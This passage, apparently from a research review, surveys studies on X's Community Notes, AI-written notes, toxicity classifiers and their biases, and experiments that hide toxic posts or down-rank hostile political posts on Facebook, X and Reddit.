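So the rule seems to treat most languages evenly, and the problem is a shortage of raters. X has special models for smaller communities, but none of the 149 displayed Greek-script notes owed its status to one. Lowering the threshold for small languages would get more notes displayed, but an organised group would then need fewer accounts to take over. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters instead and, where there are too few, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

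### A small number of busy raters

Even in widely used languages, a few busy contributors can affect which notes appear. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of the 1.3 million raters they studied had supplied 80% of the 184 million ratings. On notes about posts by identifiable Democrats and Republicans, the busiest tenth of raters were the most sharply divided, and they leaned towards the Republicans. Busy raters also returned to notes about the same authors far more often than chance would produce.

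Nudo and colleagues then reran X's published software without the most active raters. When they removed ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 notes (3%) lost their displayed status, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. They also removed the busiest 10,000 raters, who are under 1% of the total. Of the notes with "not helpful" status in either the original run or the new one, about 69% had it in both.

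Ten people should not matter that much in a system of this size, but the result does not mean that they were pushing their own side's notes through. Because the system penalizes notes with few ratings, a note just above the threshold can fall below it when it loses any ratings, including fair ones. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect comes from who the raters are. The simulation also assumes that other contributors would not have rated more if the busiest had left, though they might have.

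Deliberate abuse is a separate worry. Truong and colleagues simulated raters and notes, so they knew in advance which notes deserved to appear. According to summaries in *Two Fault Lines* and by Nudo and colleagues, the algorithm hid a substantial share of helpful notes and was very sensitive to bias among raters. Small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared and suppress reliable ones. The simulations don't show how often anyone exploits these weaknesses on X.

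### Weighting raters by consistency

X already tries to limit bad ratings by checking whether people's past ratings matched the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues think this check also does harm, because people who often disagree with the majority can keep their standing by rating notes to match the outcome they expect. The system then loses the independent opinions it needs.

They looked for this after September 2022, when Twitter began tying the right to write notes to a score for agreement with outcomes. The share of raters on the majority's side of the line rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Among those still on the minority's side, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Raters who joined before the change shifted more than newcomers. Minority raters also became more likely to avoid controversial subjects.

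The researchers compared ratings before and after October 1, 2022, but other changes around that date make it hard to attribute the difference to the score. Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States that month, and Musk took over the company at the end of it. Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around this time. Any of these changes could have affected who rated notes and how they rated them.

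The proposed fix weights raters by consistency instead of agreement. It first fits the usual model and measures how far each person's ratings fall from the model's predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each rater by 1 divided by their average squared error. A rater who is typically off by 0.2 gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, and one who is off by 0.4 gets 1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.25. Someone who always disagrees with the majority can still have a high weight if the disagreement is predictable.

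Alimohammadi and colleagues tested this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones. The average error fell by 5.7% and the median error by 28%, which suggests that the method improves typical predictions but does little to reduce the largest errors. They also expect notes to appear sooner, since the model would need fewer ratings to make a reliable estimate.

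That is promising, but the test measured only how well the model predicted ratings, not whether better notes appeared or contributors became more candid. Consistency is also an odd standard for trustworthiness, since a partisan who approves every note from one side is extremely consistent, and so is a program that does the same. The model would still discount their approval as partisan, but a group of such accounts would have more influence on what the model treats as partisan. Nudo and colleagues suggest the blunter remedy of capping how much any one rater can contribute or reducing the weight of the busiest raters.

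### Notes written by AI

Changing who writes the notes has had a larger practical effect. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the arrangement X now uses, in which AI may write notes but only people rate them. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the first year after X adopted it. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had notes proposed only by AI writers and 30% had notes proposed only by people. Without AI writers, many of the posts in the first group might have had no note.

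AI writers can also shorten the wait for a note. X sends them posts that users have flagged, and the most productive writers also get posts picked out by weaker signals, such as someone asking X's chatbot whether a post is true. The median post in the largest feed was about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest. X's own Community Writer uses the largest feed, and it was first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note.

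In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran the most careful comparison of the quality of AI and human notes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The smaller figure may matter more because the system needs approval from both sides.

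X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. When a post had both, the human note had usually come first and so collected more ratings. To correct for this, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average intercept (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed was not statistically significant.

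Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources and less likely to call them biased, but they were also more likely to call them unnecessary. On posts with both kinds of note, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The program sometimes corrected jokes or opinions as if they were factual claims. Its advantage was clearest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and it had little or no advantage on AI-generated images and videos.

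AI writers can relieve a shortage of notes, and well-sourced, neutral wording may win over some opponents, but AI writers don't add raters or change the rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's problem was still visible before the November 2026 midterm elections, when AI was already writing a large share of notes. In October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that X's notes had missed the vast majority of false claims about the vote, including some that Musk had promoted (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

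### Meta and the other platforms

YouTube and TikTok have introduced similar systems. TikTok reported that its version, Footnotes, had tens of thousands of contributors in its first year. Meta has gone furthest. It replaced its American fact-checkers with notes, and in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company was suggesting its work with traditional fact-checkers could end.

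Meta announced the tests with figures from the program's first year and a half in the United States. The program had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and over 200 million Americans saw a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, pointed out that this is about one published note for every 28 contributors. He worried that people who never see their notes appear will stop writing them. The figures also don't include how many false posts had no note.

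One outside check suggests that many false posts get no note. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. A single website's choices are not a fair sample of everything false on Instagram, and notes may cover posts that the site never examined. Still, 3% is a poor result for a system that might replace the work such websites do for Meta.

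The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, also objected, urging the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reach a similar view from the data on X. They want platforms to compare how the two approaches handle contested election claims before replacing one with the other.

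The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since Meta made that substitution. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a review published the day after the vote, found that Meta's notes reached politicians' posts, but that the volunteers behaved differently from professionals and did not always check a fact.

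## Hiding toxic posts and lowering hostile ones

Unlike Community Notes, which doesn't change the order of the feed, some experiments hide posts that a program scores as toxic or move politically hostile posts further down. Most of these experiments use browser extensions, which participants install to edit a website on their own computer, so the researchers don't need the platform's permission.

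### What a toxicity score means

Many of these studies use Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a piece of text a toxicity score. Google released it in 2017, and The New York Times soon announced that it would use it to open most of its articles to comments. By 2021 Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the technology news site OODA Loop.

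To train a classifier of this kind, a company first asks people to read comments and mark the toxic ones. If four out of ten annotators mark a comment as toxic, its label is 0.4. The software then learns to predict these labels from the text, so a new post's score is the predicted share of annotators who would call it toxic. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts that scored above 0.33, meaning that at least a third of annotators would probably call them toxic.

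The toxicity score measures how widely people would agree that a post is toxic, not how much harm the post does. A crude insult might score 0.95 because almost everyone finds it rude, while a veiled threat might score 0.5 because half the annotators miss it.

Results also depend heavily on the definition. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran two Jigsaw classifiers on about 6.5 million distinct posts and comments. The toxicity classifier flagged 10.1% of them. A classifier for "alienation", meaning language that treats opponents as inferior or less human, flagged 6.0%. The two classifiers overlapped on only 3.5% of the items, little more than a quarter of those that either one flagged.

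Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate product for this task. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure. Once the service ends, nobody will be able to score new posts with the same model, and a score of 0.33 from a replacement may pick out different posts. That will make it harder to tell whether a platform has become more or less toxic since the earlier studies.

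### Dialect, reclaimed words and angry complaints

A classifier trained on annotators' labels can reproduce the annotators' mistakes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. So at least part of the bias came from the labels, and a model that predicted those labels perfectly would still be biased.

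Reclaimed words cause a similar problem. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by well-known drag queens and found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use insults among themselves as jokes or signs of affection, but a classifier given only the words has no information about who is speaking to whom.

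Angry complaints are harder because the classifier may score them correctly. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord is a lying crook who left her children without heat for a month. The post is rude, and many annotators would say so even if every word were true. If the landlord replies with a polite lie, a toxicity penalty will lower her post but not his. Better training would not fix this, because the score is meant to measure rudeness and her post is ruder.

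Unlike Perspective, newer language models can follow a written definition and read the surrounding conversation, which should help with reclaimed words. Dialect may still be a problem. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. The study did not test toxicity scoring, and its models are now old, but it gives platforms a reason to test a new model on their users' dialects before relying on it.

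### Less toxicity, less engagement

In an earlier experiment, two of the economists behind the mental health study and two other researchers used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxic content makes people curious, which may explain why it holds their attention even when it doesn't benefit them.

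A platform that ranks by engagement would therefore lose money by hiding toxic posts, at least in the short run. Some users also moved part of their time to other social media sites, though not to more toxic ones.

The experiment's one clear benefit was that people who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it. The experiment probably understates this effect because it changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept their ordinary feeds and posted as before. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, those friends would probably write fewer of them too.

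### Six weeks without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then tested whether hiding toxic posts improves mental health. They recruited English-speaking Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, in one wave during the 2024 election campaign and another in the summer of 2025. The extension hid toxic posts and comments from 60% of participants. The other 40% either kept their usual feeds or had a similar amount of content hidden at random.

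The filter removed nearly all toxic items, which made up 7.75% of what the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered group saw. But after six weeks, the filtered group had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the comparison groups, relative to each group's starting level.

| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression combined | +0.15 standard deviations |
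| Anxiety (0 to 21) | +0.7 points |
| Depression (0 to 27) | +1.0 points |
| Share with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 standard deviations |

About 31% of participants had at least moderate symptoms before the experiment, so a 12-point increase is large. The researchers estimated the loss in quality of life at about $158 per person over the six weeks.

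There are good reasons to take the result seriously. Hiding posts at random had no significant effect on symptoms, so a shorter or disrupted feed does not seem to be the cause. The two waves gave similar estimates. The researchers changed some details of their preregistered analysis, but the original version also shows harm, of 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Jigsaw, which helped pay for the study, had no obvious interest in this finding.

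The study's main weakness is its sample. The researchers planned to enrol about 2,578 people but enrolled only 1,394, and the main analysis covers 664 of them. Dropout was about equal in the filtered and unfiltered groups, which makes bias less likely, but with so few people the effect on symptoms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations.

The lower end of that range is easier to believe. The paper cites an experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and another in which it improved emotional state by about 0.06. It would be surprising if hiding one item in thirteen harmed people more than leaving the whole site helped them. The economists reply that the effects of leaving a platform partly cancel out, because people lose company but also stop comparing themselves with others.

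Even a small harm would matter for the choice of objective. The extension worked as designed and removed nearly all toxic content. If the goal was to make readers feel better, the objective was misspecified.

### Why a cleaner feed might feel lonelier

The economists had expected two opposing effects. Removing abuse from a feed might make hostility and discrimination seem rarer, and people who see them as rarer tend to have better mental health. But even a hostile argument shows that other people are around and care about the same events, so hiding it removes some of this social presence.

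They found no sign that filtering gave people a kinder picture of the world. Participants with filtered feeds gave much the same answers as the others about how often discrimination happens and how generous strangers are, but they reported feeling lonelier. The harm was also larger among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts and fewer from public figures and organisations. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook, 0.21 for those who mainly used X, and 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends.

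Partisanship may also have contributed to the harm. The estimated harm was 0.19 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, but 0.03 for independents. Much of the political content that the extension hid came from the participants' own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's party and 11% favoured the other, with the rest unclear. Partisans with filtered feeds would thus have seen fewer posts from allies arguing for their side.

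This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The researchers added the loneliness questions in October 2024, after the first wave had unexpectedly shown worse mental health. Only people in the second wave answered them both before and after the six weeks, which leaves about 171 participants. A programming error also dropped one of the three questions on the standard loneliness scale. A new experiment that measured loneliness as a main outcome from the start would test the explanation much better.

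Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not recommend giving up on moderation. They studied people who read toxic posts, but much of the case for moderation concerns the people those posts attack. Online hate speech can also lead to violence offline. They suggest that platforms could cover a toxic post with a warning that users can click through, or be more lenient with posts from friends than with posts from public figures.

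### Rude posts and politically hostile ones

A toxicity filter is also a poor way to reduce hostility between parties, because most toxic posts are not political. In the mental health study, only about 9% of the toxic posts in participants' Facebook feeds were political. On X the figure was 25% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans. The filter also misses hostility expressed politely, such as a courteous argument that the other party's voters should lose the right to vote.

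Reducing toxicity can still be one part of a broader objective, as in a ranker described in the next section that combined it with bridging. Other designs can also reduce toxicity as a side effect. Northwestern University (2026) reported that a more diverse feed on the social network Bluesky cut exposure to toxic content.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, tried to measure the political content directly. They took a concept that social scientists already measure with surveys, rewrote the survey's definitions as instructions for a language model, and had the model score posts. They chose antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, which political scientists had divided into eight factors for the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. The examples below are invented.

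| Factor | A post that might express it |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | "Everyone in that party is scum." |
| Support for undemocratic practices | "Our governor should ignore the court." |
| Support for partisan violence | "Their campaign staff deserve a beating." |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | "He won't accept defeat, and he has my vote." |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | "Any senator who works with them is a traitor." |
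| Social distrust | "You can't trust anyone in this country." |
| Social distance | "I'd never let one of them into my house." |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | "Those job figures are fake. Their president released them." |

### Testing the measure on prepared feeds

Jia and colleagues started with human annotators instead of a language model because automating the scoring would have little point if lowering these posts had no effect even when people scored them. The annotators agreed closely, with a score of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement.

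The researchers then tested prepared feeds of political posts in an experiment with 1,380 Democrats and Republicans. Some participants saw a feed ordered by engagement. For others, the researchers moved the most antidemocratic posts down, replaced them or put warnings on them. Other groups saw a chronological feed, a politically balanced feed or no feed.

Moving the posts down reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with the engagement feed, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. An effect of 0.25 would move someone from the median of the comparison group to about the 60th percentile for warmth towards the other party. The effects held for both liberals and conservatives. Participants did not rate these feeds as worse, engage with them less, or see them as a threat to free speech.

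Next, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, score the posts. Its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.75. In a final experiment with 558 people, moving posts down according to the model's scores again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations.

These experiments show that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about the other party soon after they read it. But participants read a short, purely political feed that the researchers had assembled. On a real platform, most people's feeds also contain sport, jokes and posts from friends, and any one post is much less likely to affect them.

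### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the measure on people's own X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, a browser extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of the eight factors each one expressed. The researchers classed posts with four or more as hostile. Examples include calls for violence and for jailing the other party's supporters (Stanford University, 2025). The server then reordered the posts and sent them back, which added about three seconds the first time the feed loaded.

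The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people finished the study. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed alone. About a third of the posts were political and about a third of those were hostile, so hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed. For the next seven days, the researchers ran two experiments side by side:

- Among 727 participants, they moved every hostile post down for a randomly chosen group and left the feeds of the others unchanged.
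- Among 529 participants, they added hostile posts to the feeds of a randomly chosen group. These posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics.

Participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer before the study and the day after it. They also answered short questions that appeared among the posts while they were scrolling. All figures below are differences from the unchanged feeds, on scales from 0 to 100.

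| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. When the researchers asked about emotions after the study, they found no significant differences, so the effects on mood probably faded quickly.

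Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since 74% said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. The study is also more convincing because opposite changes produced opposite results. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in warmth after the study runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the reported figure.

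### How big is two degrees?

The researchers found that two degrees was about three years' worth of the rise in affective polarization in the United States. That equivalence reflects the slow pace of the national trend, roughly 0.7 degrees a year, as much as the size of the effect. A change of two degrees would narrow a 60-degree gap between the two parties to 58 degrees.

Lowering hostile posts more aggressively could not produce a much larger effect, because people in the first experiment already saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. Any gain of more than two degrees from this method would have to build up over time.

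Adding hostile posts seems to have had a stronger effect relative to the change in exposure. Exposure rose by only 23%, or about 11 extra posts a day, and people became 2.5 degrees colder. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since the researchers chose the added posts to suit each user's politics. Still, the result suggests that a small increase in a feed's hostility can affect its readers.

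Computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing which side people hear from often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. This difference helps to explain why the 2020 experiments with Meta found no effect on polarization. Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, said in the same article that the later study of X's algorithm appeared to contradict the Meta result.

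These results may not conflict. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is a reasonable guess, a two-degree change is only 0.1 standard deviations, and the Meta experiment on like-minded sources could have missed an effect that small.

### What happened to engagement

Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2024 that neither change significantly affected time spent, likes or reposts, though most of the small differences showed less engagement with a less hostile feed. For example, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of what they saw, while the comparison group liked 5.0%.

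According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covers the version in Science, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged with a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the same version, also reports less time and fewer likes. A modest drop in engagement seems likely, since hiding toxic posts also reduced it.

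Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones in this study, but hostile posts did not get more than other political posts. An engagement ranker could therefore raise hostile posts simply because they are about politics.

### Would it work elsewhere?

The experiment changed people's feeds for only a week. The effect might partly fade as people got used to the new feed, or grow as they stopped expecting the worst of their opponents. In *Down-ranking polarizing content lowers emotional temperature on social media*, Piccardi listed long-term effects and mental health among the subjects the team planned to study next.

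The toxicity experiment is a reason to pay particular attention to mental health. If toxic posts from a user's own side provide company, hostile political posts probably do too, so people who see fewer of them could be less angry during a week of scrolling and still be lonelier after six weeks. Jia told Northeastern University's news site that the team moved posts down and removed nothing because it was wary of "censorship concerns", but people who see 91% fewer posts of some kind have lost most of them, even if the posts are still available further down.

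The participants also had unusually political feeds. The researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of the people they screened. The study took place during a heated election campaign, around the time of an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal. A typical Facebook user sees far less politics, so the same change would apply to fewer posts and probably have a smaller effect.

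Everyone in the study lived in the United States, where two parties dominate and "the other party" has an obvious meaning. In a country with six parties, a voter may dislike one, tolerate three and expect her own to form a coalition with another. Researchers would need to rewrite the question about warmth and several of the eight factors for such a country, then test the new version.

### Warnings about real threats

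A more basic problem is that the measure could lower posts that warn of a real danger to democracy. Suppose a candidate has promised to jail journalists, and a user writes, "Nobody who votes for this thug can be trusted. Our senators must refuse every deal with his party, and I won't have his supporters in my house." A language model could reasonably find four factors in this post: partisan animosity, social distrust, opposition to bipartisanship and social distance. The ranker would then move it down.

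Suppose one of the candidate's supporters writes, "He should postpone the election until things calm down, and I'll vote for him whenever it happens." This post expresses only two factors, support for an undemocratic practice and support for an undemocratic candidate, so the rule doesn't lower it. The rule is based on how many kinds of hostility a post contains, and a calm call to postpone an election may contain very few.

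Lowering the threshold to two factors would catch the second post, but also many more warnings. Giving extra weight to support for violence and undemocratic practices would be better. A designer could also tell the model to separate posts that support these from posts that condemn them. That would help with news reports and careful criticism, though many sincere warnings are also full of contempt for the other side.

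Democratic and Republican readers responded similarly, but this does not show that the measure is fair, because the ranker could still treat writers in the two parties differently. If one party's leaders did more to threaten democracy, its opponents would have more reason to write angry warnings, and the ranker might push down more of their posts.

Warmth is also an incomplete measure of success in such a case. Someone who sees fewer warnings may feel better about the other party because they have dropped an unfair view of it, or because they no longer know what its leaders are planning. A feeling thermometer would give the same reading in either case. A follow-up study could test whether people with the calmer feed knew as much as everyone else about what each party's leaders had said and done.

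## Five rankers tested side by side on Facebook, X and Reddit

The experiments described so far tested different changes on different people at different times, so it is hard to say which change works best. In January 2024 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to compare several changes in one experiment. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), CHAI invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms and offered $60,000 in prizes. Psychologists use "prosocial" to describe behaviour meant to benefit others.

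According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, entrants had to explain how seeing different posts could change people's attitudes, well-being or knowledge, why the change was desirable, and why the effect would be large enough to detect. Their software also had to process a feed within half a second. The challenge received 21 entries, and a panel of academics picked eight finalists. One finalist proposed warning users against scrolling further when there was nothing good left to show them.

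The number of participants the team could find limited how many rankers it could test. It tested three of the finalists' rankers and two of its own, which were built on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* put the cost of the whole project at almost a million dollars.

### Changing three feeds at once

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Participants installed a Chrome extension that worked much like the one in the ten-day experiment on X, but on the ranked feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit. It sent the text of the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which applied the ranker assigned to that participant and returned the altered feed after half a second. For the comparison group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same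 delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups. Advertisements kept their places, as did photos and videos without captions, which had no text for the rankers to score.

More than 255,000 people started a screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. The study covers the 9,386 who completed the first full survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Each ranker's group had between 1,300 and 1,450 people, and the comparison group had about 2,700. The software assigned people to groups at random and did not change anyone's feed for the first 14 days.

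The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but no participant had used an altered feed for six months when surveyed. The two Jigsaw rankers started on September 6. The other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on October 21. Participants took a second survey in the week before the November 5 election, when those three had been running on Facebook for only a week or two. They took a third in mid-January, after about three to four months of altered feeds.

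### What each ranker did

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Measure of bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts and comments | Features of the text |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reorders posts and comments | Features of the text, minus hostile features |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts | Predicted approval from both parties |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts | None (looks for political surprise) |
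| Add News | Adds news, up to 15% of the feed | None |

Uprank Bridging averages six scores from Jigsaw's classifiers: reasoning, personal stories, compassion, curiosity, respect and affinity. Affinity means referring to interests or outlooks the writer shares with others. Jigsaw trained the classifiers on human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. The team dropped a seventh score, for nuance, because it mostly picked out long comments. On average, the ranker moved posts by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

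Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic uses the formula

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the same six scores. P covers divisive rhetoric and is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. T is the average of toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats.

Suppose a tenant writes a furious post about a winter without heat, and the city posts a dry notice about heating rules. The tenant's post might have B = 0.5, P = 0.6 and T = 0.4, and the notice B = 0.3, P = 0.1 and T = 0. Uprank Bridging would put the tenant's post first, by 0.5 to 0.3. The other ranker would give her post 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and the notice 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so it would put the notice first.

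Diverse Approval used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to rate from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. A post's score was the lower of the two ratings and had to be at least 3, so a post with a 5 and a 2 would fail. The replacement posts came from news outlets, politicians and civic groups. The team did not systematically check the model's ratings, so nobody knows how closely they matched what real Democrats and Republicans would have said.

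Challenging Stereotypes used a larger model, GPT-4o, to find posts that defied political expectations, such as one about a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for Black Americans or one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. It also looked for posts where the user would probably agree with the source but not with the post. The designers reasoned that people take an unwelcome view more seriously when it comes from someone on their own side. The ranker rejected posts that seemed conspiratorial or likely to provoke outrage, and it alternated between liberal and conservative posts.

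Add News inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each had a quarter of the weight, and moderate ones had half. The ranker then picked stories on topics already in the user's feed, without checking that the selection was still politically balanced.

None of the five used ratings by real people from both sides, as Community Notes does.

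### A small drop in polarization

Stray and colleagues compared how much each group's answers changed over time. For example, if polarization rose by 0.05 standard deviations in the comparison group during the campaign but by only 0.023 among people with altered feeds, the effect would be −0.027. The actual effect across all five rankers was −0.027. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

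| Outcome, all rankers together | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027* |
| Experience of the platforms | −0.038* |
| Trust in other people | +0.062* |
| News knowledge | −0.024 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 |
| Well-being | −0.003 |

An effect of 0.027 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 49th percentile for polarization. The polarization index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That change was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-degree narrowing to a very slight widening.

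Only about half of the improvement came from warmer feelings towards the other party (+0.025). The rest came from cooler feelings towards people's own party (−0.028), and neither change was significant on its own. People who think less of their own party may have become fairer, or just more disillusioned with politics.

User experience declined more than polarization did. The user experience index measures whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) rankers accounted for most of the decline.

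Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting a person's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have removed political posts people valued. The last explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed nothing, or Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts but had almost no effect on experience (−0.010). The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives a simpler explanation, which is that the team had not tested the rankers on users and refined them first.

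Polarization was one of ten main outcomes that the researchers preregistered, meaning they submitted the list to a research registry before the altered feeds began. Testing this many outcomes is a reason for caution about the polarization result. If the rankers had no real effects and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A strict correction would lower the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The published estimates imply a p-value of about 0.02 for polarization, which would miss this threshold, and about 0.002 for user experience, which would meet it.

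That correction may be too strict for the polarization result, because the designers of four of the five rankers were trying to reduce polarization, which made it the obvious outcome to look at first. The estimates for all five rankers also point the same way, but this is weaker support than five independent comparisons would give, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankers would look better.

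### Why no ranker won

| Ranker | Effect on polarization | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to +0.017 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to +0.022 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to +0.024 |

Only the top two rankers produced significant results, but they may not work better than the other three. If all five had the same true effect of −0.027, each would have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result with groups of this size, so one or two of the five would probably do so.

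Comparing the rankers directly leads to the same conclusion. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, two rankers would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be significant. The largest difference, between Add News and Diverse Approval, was 0.033. The team had planned for about 1,500 people per group, which it expected to be enough to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations, but the effects it found were less than half that size.

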